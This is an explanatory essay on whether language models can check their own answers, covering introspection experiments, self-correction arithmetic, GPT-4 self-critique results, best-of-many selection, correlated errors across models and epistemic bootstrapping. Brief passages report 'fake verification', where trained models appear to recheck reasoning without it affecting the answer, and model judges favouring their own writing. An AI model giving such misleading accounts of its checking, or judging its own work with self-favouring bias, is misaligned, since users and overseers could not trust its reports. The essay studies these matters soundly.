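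But clues in the questions often influenced the decisions to delegate at least as much as the internal signal did, and models sometimes misread those clues. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the pair to score higher than its better member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

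A second game tested whether a model knows what it would answer. The model saw a question from the earlier test and was told its answer had been wrong, but was not shown that answer. To give a different one, it had to work out what it had probably said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did when told the answer had been lost in transmission. The best models made only about half the changes they should have. Ackerman sometimes told a model that a right answer had been wrong, so success showed that the model could predict its own answer, not that it could judge whether the answer was right.

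### Putting a concept into a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and test whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports such tests on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a user asked about dust and subtracted its average activations when users asked about other things. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

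Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial with the injected concept "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

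Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to checking a solution. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said that it was an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model seems to compare its output with what it was about to say. This could catch slips, but not a wrong answer that the model had intended to give.

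Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) says the results "looked a lot like introspection". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that models may notice only that something is unusual. The researchers added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, could distinguish injections (changes to their activations) from ordinary trials, but they also labelled the obsessive prompts as injections. The models still couldn't tell injections from these prompts when the researchers offered "a manipulated prompt" as a third answer.

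Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, so their results don't refute his. They also object to some studies that asked models to predict labels calculated from the models' own hidden states, because simple classifiers that saw only the input words did just as well. Success in those studies therefore didn't require access to internal states.

Other results suggest that models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found signs in the middle layers of a Qwen model that it had detected an injected concept, even when its written answer denied it. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also carried about a third of the information needed to identify perfectly which of nine concepts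 the researchers had injected.

This fits with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model can report on only a small part of its internal processing. A model's hidden states could therefore contain a signal of correctness that doesn't affect the confidence the model states. Gurnee's team, like Lindsey, works at Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the company's strongest models directly. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concluded that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection, and that researchers with access to the leading models now have to show that those models are different.

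Such a signal may be useful for verification whether or not it counts as true introspection. But a signal that responds to unusual internal states will catch a wrong answer only if being wrong makes those states unusual.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Some errors apparently can't be detected from a model's internal states. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheang Seng Chi and colleagues, which found that when a model answers wrongly because it recalls a false association from training, its internal states are indistinguishable from those behind right answers.

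Suppose an old reference book misprinted the date of a battle, and thousands of web pages copied the mistake. A model trained on those pages gives the wrong date with 98% confidence, and gives the same date if asked a hundred times. It may still be perfectly calibrated, since a calibrated model gets 2% of the answers it gives with 98% confidence wrong, and this date can be one of them. A user who checks only the low-confidence answers won't find the mistake.

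Better introspection would not help a model that had learned the wrong date for a battle from a misprint. With perfect access to its own states, the model could truthfully report that it had seen the date many times and recalled it easily, but this would not establish when the battle took place. To find the error, the model would need evidence that doesn't come from the misprint, such as a letter written on the day of the battle.

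## Whether a second look improves the answer

Self-correction means revising a solution after reassessing it, with no outside information about whether it was right. A model could catch some of its mistakes this way, such as a minus sign dropped halfway through a calculation, because the calculation itself is enough to reveal the slip. It can't catch a misprinted date, because that takes outside information. In practice, self-correction can also make a model's answers worse, because the model may change answers that were right.

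### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then reviews its answers, corrects 20% of the wrong ones and makes 10% of the right ones wrong. It gains 4 right answers and loses 8, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. Accuracy falls even though the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

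In general, let $a$ be the accuracy before the review, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)r,$$

so the review helps only if $(1-a)\,r > a\,s$. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoiling rate. At 95%, it has to be more than nineteen times as high. A way of reviewing that helps a weak solver can therefore harm a strong one.

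If the model repeats the review and the two rates stay the same, accuracy in the example falls to 73.2% after the second review and 71.2% after the third, and it approaches $r/(r+s)$, which is two thirds here. A model that started at 50% would improve towards the same figure.

Self-correction is also harder than filtering, because the model has to replace the answers it rejects. Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 92% are right, but 22 questions in every 100 are left without an answer. The solver tries these again. Suppose it gets 60% of the eight it first answered correctly right again, but only 20% of the other 14, which are harder for it. The final accuracy is 79.6%, slightly lower than at the start. The verifier doesn't help self-correction here, despite a clearly positive generation-verification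 gap, because the solver is unlikely to fix its wrong answers.

### The dispute over early results

Two methods published in 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to rewrite it. In Reflexion, an agent that fails at a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Both teams reported gains. The Reflexion paper called self-reflection "extremely useful to learn complex tasks over a handful of trials", as quoted in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024).

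Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues replied in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which traced some of the reported gains to the use of correct labels. Those experiments used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the example above, this would raise accuracy to 84% instead of letting it fall to 76%. But someone who already has the right answers doesn't need the model to correct itself. Without the labels, the models struggled to improve their reasoning and sometimes got worse.

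Labels help most when there are few possible answers. Stechly and colleagues point out that a simple program that never repeats an answer can solve a four-option multiple-choice question if it is told up to three times that it is wrong. They also questioned the early evidence because some tests used problems that the models already solved well, which left little to correct. Other tests used tasks such as creative writing, where no answer is definitely right and sometimes another language model did the scoring. In some cases, researchers could get the same improvement without self-critique by adding missing general information to the original question.

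### GPT-4 as its own critic

To avoid these problems, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check every answer. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a small network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it has to plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the usual terms replaced by unrelated words, so a plan may include a step such as "succumb object a". Each problem has a great many possible answers, so ruling out a few reveals little about the correct one.

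GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in a separate request. If it accepted the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise, GPT-4 received the criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the GPT-4 checker with conventional programs that never accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. In one version, these sound verifiers reported only that an answer was wrong, and in another they also identified the first error.

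The researchers then removed the feedback. They asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 or 25 times, without showing it any earlier attempt, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. They also tried majority voting over 15 answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each setup.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
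| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, yes or no | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote of 15 | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-criticism made the results worse in three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, this happened because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (95.8%). At that rate it would have accepted fewer than one of the 16 colourings it got right at the first attempt. It kept revising the rest until time ran out, and by then most were wrong. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that did not exist and overlooked the real clash. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans.

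Accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, because most were wrong and it rejected nearly all of them. It accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was, if anything, a slight sign that a colouring was wrong.

The Game of 24 result is more puzzling. Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's score from 5% to 3%, even though GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct expressions and only 10% of incorrect ones, which should make it a useful filter even for a solver that is right 5% of the time. One possible explanation is that the researchers measured these rates on a thousand puzzles but tested self-criticism on only the last hundred, the ones that take people longest. GPT-4's mistakes on those may have been harder for it to spot. GPT-4 also rejected some expressions after correctly calculating their value as 24.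 When the researchers showed it only correct expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked just 79.1% as correct.

The exception is Blocksworld, where self-criticism raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct plans and wrongly accepted 19% of incorrect ones. With a sound verifier that indicated only whether a plan was correct, it scored 60%, but on 100 problems the five-point difference could be chance. So even GPT-4 could improve by checking its own work where it wrongly rejected few enough correct answers.

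In most of the tasks, a sound verifier's explanations added little to its bare verdicts. Repeated guessing without feedback kept most of the gain, and 25 guesses did better than any kind of feedback in every task but Blocksworld. Extra guesses also take little compute, since the model doesn't have to process a growing record of its failures. The researchers conclude that the improvement came mostly from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. But they overstate this when they say that the amount of feedback made very little difference. In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh guesses.

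### Giving a sound verifier the last word

Subbarao Kambhampati and his group recommend a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes solutions and external sound verifiers decide which to accept. The best argument for it is that sound verifiers reject every wrong solution, so a less reliable model leaves more problems unsolved but doesn't make the system return wrong answers. This holds regardless of how badly GPT-4 did.

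A very accurate judge can't replace this guarantee, because a loop gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge accepts only 1% of wrong solutions, and its mistakes are independent. If the solver fails 15 times in a row, there is a 14% chance that the judge accepts at least one of those failures. A sound verifier would accept none, even after a million attempts. Lean was the verifier for the Riemann hypothesis, so the model's failed attempts did no harm.

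The argument is convincing wherever a sound verifier exists, but people wrote the verifiers in these experiments: a standard algebra program, a standard plan checker, and a short loop that compares the colours at the two ends of each connection. Most practical tasks have no such program. For these, Stechly and colleagues propose using several partial critics, each of which checks what it can, and treating agreement among them as verification. That may be a sensible way to build a system, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since every critic might miss the same fault.

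### Learning to recheck

The 2024 experiments tested a model that had no special training in checking its work. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and some of these models began to recheck their work without being asked. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to this behaviour in its R1 model, and researchers nicknamed such instances "aha moments".

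*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later analyses found most of this rechecking to be "fake verification", in which the model appears to go back over its reasoning but the step hardly affects the final answer. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models with such training gain very little from a separate check of their own answers.

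Chen and colleagues investigated whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check its solutions. They trained three small Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving the problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. In each batch that the second copy judged, half of the solutions were right and half were wrong, so it couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

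All the models then judged solutions that another model had written. The smallest model's verdicts were right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after it learned to solve problems and 62.3% after it learned to judge. Learning to solve made the middle model's judgements worse. The researchers conclude that better solving doesn't bring better self-checking. Their results for the largest model are less clear, because learning to solve raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as learning to judge, which raised it to 69.5%.

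Learning to judge also taught the models to solve, which was the more surprising result. On six sets of mathematics problems, the largest model averaged 38.4% after learning only to judge its solutions, and 38.9% after learning to solve. The model trained as a judge also wrote about a quarter as much text. When the researchers inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions and had the models continue, the judge-trained model recovered much more often than the others. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, and gave the largest model an average of 40.3%.

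Self-checking after training also improved majority voting, but only a little. When the smallest judge-trained model combined its votes with its own verdicts, its score rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on one set of problems and from 25.8% to 27.2% on another. For the untrained model and the one trained to solve, adding their own verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered the score. On the Minerva set, the untrained model's score fell from 14.3% to 10.7%. So the 2024 finding that an unprepared model may harm its results by checking them still held for small models in 2026, though training could remove the harm.

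That training depended on correctness labels. A program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with the mark. The usual training that led models to recheck their work unprompted also depends on such labels. After training, the model checks its work without labels, but it learned from them what a right solution looks like.

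Some methods with self-verification in their names use even more outside help. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to search the web to answer questions about pictures and mark each piece of text it found as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 marked the same pieces after seeing the correct answer, and the model received a higher reward if its marks agreed with GPT-5's. The finished model works without GPT-5. Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, had GPT-4o write solutions and look for errors in them repeatedly until it reached the known answer or a step limit. A smaller model learned to imitate the successful attempts, and then a stronger model ranked the smaller model's new attempts. Both trained models learned the habit of checking from other models.

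### Choosing among many attempts

A model can also use its judgement to choose between finished answers instead of revising one. In the loop that GPT-4 ran, a judge that was too strict rejected right answers and often ended up with worse ones. Choosing between answers, as TD-Gammon does with moves, avoids this problem because scoring every answer too low does no harm as long as the right answers still score highest.

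Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) scaled up this method in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, where they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and then judge each answer 50 times. Each answer's score was the share of favourable judgements, and if the top scores were close, the model compared those answers directly. No step used an answer key or a formal checker.

| | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Best of 200 by self-checking |
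|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Gemini solved more problems with self-checking than with majority voting. It also did slightly better than o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had specially trained to reason. Each figure comes from a single run because the method is so expensive, and one of the tests, AIME, has only 15 problems, but self-checking beat majority voting on all four tests.

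By checking its own attempts, a model can find a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. On one AIME problem, the correct answer was 601, but only one of Gemini's 200 attempts reached it, while 124 gave the answer 1. A majority vote would have chosen 1, and more attempts would not have changed that. When Gemini checked the attempts, it scored the one that reached 601 at 98% and those that gave 1 at no more than 36%. Another wrong answer, 6, scored 76%, so the model would probably have chosen it if no attempt had reached 601.

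Zhao and colleagues found that the model chose correctly more often when it had more attempts to choose from, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could mislead it. This held even among questions where at least one attempt was right. They explain that some right answers have gaps or minor slips in their reasoning, and that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer whose reasoning is clean and easy to confirm.

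These results contradict the view that a language model can only supply ideas and needs something else to check them. Newer training doesn't explain the success, since Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from the same period as the GPT-4 experiments. But judging 200 answers 50 times each takes 10,000 judgements per question, whereas GPT-4 judged each attempt once. Zhao and colleagues also got better verdicts by having the model compare answers, because a disagreement shows where an error may be, and by having it rewrite an answer as a formal proof before judging it. They describe leading models' checking without such help as remarkably weak.

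Comparison helps with programming too. *V1* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each of 300 real software problems and then chose one. The model saw only the problem description and the proposed changes and could not run anything, so this was self-verification in the strict sense. The first fix it wrote was right for 26.3% of the problems. When it scored the fixes one at a time and took the best, it solved 28.3%, and when it compared them in pairs, it solved 33.3%.

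A judge can also get more out of each verdict. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, start from the fact that a model assigns a probability to every score it might give, and ordinary judging keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a model rates two solutions from 1 to 5. For one it gives a probability of 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, and for the other 90% to a 4 and 10% to a 5. An ordinary judge gives both a 4. The averages are 4.4 and 4.1, so the judge does have a preference, and the new method uses it:

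$$R = \sum_{g} p(g)\, g,$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of the score $g$. The researchers use 20 levels instead of five, repeat each judgement several times, and average over three narrower questions, such as whether the solution meets every requirement of the task.

In one example, two attempts to speed up a database query both produced a faster query. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the failed one never made that comparison. In 100 trials, an ordinary judge chose the successful attempt 12 times and called a tie 88 times. The new method chose the successful attempt 77 times and the failed one 23 times. This is better than breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss, which would give about 56 correct choices. However, the new method sometimes chose the failed attempt, which the ordinary judge never did.

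In most of the paper's results, a different model judges the attempts, so they are not examples of self-verification. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% at the first attempt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts, the figure rose to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini missed a correct solution in 5.6% of tasks. In an earlier post about the method, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the attempts and the same Gemini model judging them.

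In August 2026 the team's method also improved the score of a model that judged its own work. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and judged them itself, and its score rose from 79% to 88%. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in its headline that "self-verification" had carried an open model past Anthropic's Fable 5 (*「自验证」框架让开源模型反超 Fable 5，冲上 GitHub 热榜*, 2026). The gain would be about five points instead of nine if measured from the 82.7% that DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives for the July version of V4 Flash on the same test without this method. The two starting scores may differ because of a different version or set-up.

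In these tasks the judge also has more evidence than a model rereading its own proof. An attempt at a Terminal-Bench task includes the commands the agent typed and the computer's output, and one of the three questions in Kwok and colleagues' method is whether that output contains signs of failure. The model needs no answer key to read an error message, but this part of the evidence comes from running programs rather than from the model reflecting on its work.

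The newer methods lack the guarantee that Kambhampati's group wanted. With a success rate of 88%, V4 Flash chose a failed attempt as its best about one time in eight. The benchmark's human-written tests identified those failures afterwards. Someone using the same model on a new task without such tests would not know whether the attempt it chose had failed.

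## Whether a machine's check of itself is independent evidence

When people have no outside test for a task, they have only the model's own verdict on its work. Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a similar problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". In his example, a man is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he pictures a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein argues that the picture can't confirm the memory if nothing can test the picture itself. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

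Wittgenstein was discussing whether someone could define a word purely for private use, but his objection also applies to a model that rereads its own proof. Rereading still has some use. A second copy of a newspaper can reveal that a smudge has turned a 3 into an 8, though it can't reveal a reporter's mistake, which is in every copy. Similarly, rereading can catch a slip the model made once, but not an error it repeats each time.

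### The gauge that confirmed itself

Philosophers call a version of this problem bootstrapping. In the standard example, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000, a driver called Roxanne has a working fuel gauge but no reason to believe that it works. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for ten days, she credits the gauge with a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable.

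Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is hard to find the faulty step in her reasoning. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) lays out the steps. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, she seems justified in believing that the gauge was right that day. If so, she seems justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days, and then that it is reliable. Stewart Cohen (2002) traced the problem of such "easy knowledge" to letting a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. Barnett largely agrees, and thinks Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she trusted an unverified gauge.

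If circularity alone disqualified a machine's checks, it might disqualify human ones too, because people rely on their senses and memory to check their senses and memory. James Van Cleve argued that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was mostly optimistic that people can justify their trust in a source of belief despite some circularity.

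Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, identifies a more specific fault in Roxanne's procedure. She will conclude that the gauge was right whatever it reads, and an investigation can't support a conclusion unless it could also have counted against it. If she had checked the tank with a dipstick, the result might have contradicted the gauge.

Barnett's other example is closer to asking a model whether its answer is right. Raymond meets a stranger who may be a knight, a knave or a fool. Knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks whether the stranger is a knight, hears "yes", and believes it. Barnett holds that this can't justify Raymond's belief, though the answer does carry a little information. If the three kinds are equally common, a "yes" raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, because a fool would have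 said "no" half the time. Ten "yes" answers in a row almost rule out a fool and bring the chance to nearly 50%, but more answers can't raise it above that, because a knave would also say "yes" every time. Similarly, if a model keeps giving the same verdict, it isn't guessing at random, but it may be consistently wrong. Raymond could tell a knight from a knave by asking a question whose answer he already knew.

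### The premise that fails

Applied to machines, the objection runs as follows:

1. A check supports a solution only if a wrong solution would be less likely to pass it than a right one.
2. In self-verification, the same model produces the solution and checks it.
3. If the same model does both, whatever led it to make a mistake will also lead it to accept the mistake.
4. The model's wrong solutions are therefore as likely to pass as its right ones.
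5. So its approval does not support the solution.

The third premise is the weak one. Roxanne would read the gauge and the dipstick with the same eyes, but a stuck needle on the gauge has no effect on the dipstick. Suppose a model solves $3x+7=22$, makes a mistake in the subtraction and gets 6. If it puts 6 back into the equation, it gets 25 instead of 22 and can detect the error. The same model did both calculations, but the second did not involve the subtraction it got wrong. The premise also fails when the check brings in new evidence, such as the output of a program. It is nearly true when a model recalls the same false fact twice.

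The strength of a check as evidence depends on $t$, the share of right answers it accepts, and $q$, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/q$. In the earlier example, the check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so acceptance triples the odds and raises a 50% chance of being right to 75%. If a second check is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, passing both raises the chance to 90%, and passing a third such check raises it to 96%. If every further check repeats the first verdict, the chance stays at 75%. If the causes of the model's errors also affect its first check, $q$ rises towards $t$, and when the two are equal, even the first acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

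### What agreement between samples adds

Majority voting depends on independence in the same way. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 70% of the time. If three samples are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343+0.441 = 0.784.$$

If each of three samples is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, majority voting raises accuracy to 78.4%. If the samples are fully dependent, they are all right or all wrong together, and accuracy stays at 70%.

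Real samples fall in between. The program draws each one separately, but the same model is answering the same question, and it is right more often on some questions than on others. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority vote of three samples is right on 97.2% of the easier questions and 50% of the harder ones, or 73.6% overall, and extra samples could not raise that above 75%. On a question that the model gets right only 30% of the time, a vote of three lowers the chance of a right answer to 21.6%.

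*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement among a model's answers predicts that they are right, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They asked each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed in 77% of cases. In those cases the majority answer was right 52% of the time, compared with 48% over all the questions, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. On 28% of the questions, everyone who ran the model got strong agreement on a wrong answer.

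GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and the result varied. Agreement was associated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, though never strongly. It was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that prompt, 28% of the smaller model's strongly agreed answers were wrong. Ding also shuffled the multiple-choice options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list rather than from the content of the questions.

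### Checking itself, its relatives and strangers

If a model's mistakes tend to survive its own checks, another model should be a better verifier. Lu and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, covering 37 models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks included logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and questions on common sense, science and social science. The main comparison used 21 models that had been trained further after pretraining. Each judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Llama3), and those of models from other families.

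Verifier gain, the accuracy added by keeping only the solutions a verifier accepts, was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when models from other families checked them. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

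Lu and colleagues then tested whether similarity explained the pattern. They converted different models' solutions to the same problems into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and compared the lists. The more alike a solver and a verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Between families, the gain also fell clearly as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a trend. The researchers left self-checking out of this analysis because it gave only one data point per model, so the idea that self-checking fails because a model is most similar to itself is a natural extrapolation from these results.

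Self-checking may have helped only a little because the newer models had already checked their work while solving, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Shared bias may also explain the small gain, since a model can find its own kind of reasoning convincing even when it is wrong.

The further training that led Qwen models to accept more of their own wrong answers also reduced the gain from self-checking in Qwen2.5. These models hardly ever wrote phrases such as "let me check", which suggests that prior checking can't fully explain the reduction. The same training made them better at verifying solutions from other model families. We would expect this pattern if a model's solutions and its checks of them shared the same biases.

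But part of the difference may come from the solvers. A strong model that checks itself is checking a solver that makes mistakes mostly on hard problems, which leaves little room for improvement. Its average for other families includes many weaker solvers, whose mistakes are more obvious. Song and colleagues had already found that a fixed verifier helps less as the solver gets stronger. The family labels are also imprecise, since the four "DeepSeek" models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its R1 model. Some pairs counted as unrelated were therefore related, which probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

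### Mistakes that different models share

Even unrelated models make errors that are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance among three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

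Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. As models improve, it may become harder to find two that make different mistakes.

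When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions that model had got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with voting. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which the paper concludes that the group "knows" nearly all the answers. That overstates what the group knows, because with fifteen models and a short list of options, one of them will often be right by luck. The best model also beat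 the vote partly because weaker models outvoted it. But without an answer key, nobody would have known which model was best.

### Favouring one's own writing

A judge may also favour its own work because of how it is written. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models can recognise their own writing and favour it when judging. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews later work that found a similar preference for the output of models from the same family. Some of that research links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and a model's own writing is predictable to it.

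The early measurements did not account for the possibility that a good model rates its own answers above other models' because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a reference judgement of an answer's quality from the model's own score, so that only the excess counts as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers more often than it prefers those of an equally capable model. This comparison is needed because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may just be bad at judging a hard question. The same kind of control would help separate bias from difficulty in Lu and colleagues' results.

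Self-preference does limited harm to self-verification if it raises the scores of all the model's solutions equally. A model that adds one point out of ten to each of its own solutions can still choose correctly between them, but a wrong solution that deserved 6 will now pass a cutoff of 7. The problem is more serious when a model scores its mistakes as highly as its correct work, because then no cutoff can separate them.

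### Getting a second opinion from the same model

The simplest way to make a model's check more independent is to start a new conversation, so that the model judges the solution without the false starts and assumptions that came before it. Lu and colleagues did this, using a prompt that told the model it was a teacher marking a student's answer. The strongest models still gained very little from checking themselves. The study did not compare these checks with checks in the original conversation, so the fresh start may have helped somewhat. But a new conversation does not remove any false beliefs the model acquired in training.

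Changing what a model is asked to do can help more than repeating the same check. OSVerify, which divides the checking between two agents, found the error in the Manin constant proof that twelve fresh rounds of checking had missed, though this is a single case.

A model can also check an answer by working backwards from it. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had a model write several candidate answers to a question, then hid one of the numbers in the question and asked the model to work it out from each candidate. In one example, Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The candidates are 2 and 18. With the 10 hidden, a model told that Adam has 8 apples and Jackie has 2 more can work out that Jackie has 10, which matches the original question. If Jackie had 18 more, she would have 26,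 which doesn't match. The researchers hid each number in turn, repeated the test several times and chose the candidate with the most matches.

They hide every number because some are irrelevant to the answer. If someone works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is about weekend earnings, no answer would let the model recover the 9. A check that hid only that number would reject a correct solution.

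With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, backward checking raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 60.8% to 65.1%. Majority voting alone reached 78.0%, and adding backward checking raised that only to 78.3%, probably because both methods catch the same random slips and miss the same misinterpretations. In the apple problem, a model that interprets "how many more" as "how many altogether" will answer 18. If it works backwards with the same misinterpretation, it will subtract 8 from 18 and recover the 10. In the researchers' example, the wrong answer passed the check once and the right one passed four times. The method needs no answer key, but people designed the procedure and wrote the worked examples in the prompt.

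A third option is to solve the problem by a different method and compare the results. If the two methods share no steps, a mistake in one is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in the other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method. The gain may still be modest. When Weng and colleagues had GPT-3 solve the arithmetic problems by writing short programs, adding backward checks raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.9%. Both methods still depended on how the model had understood the question.

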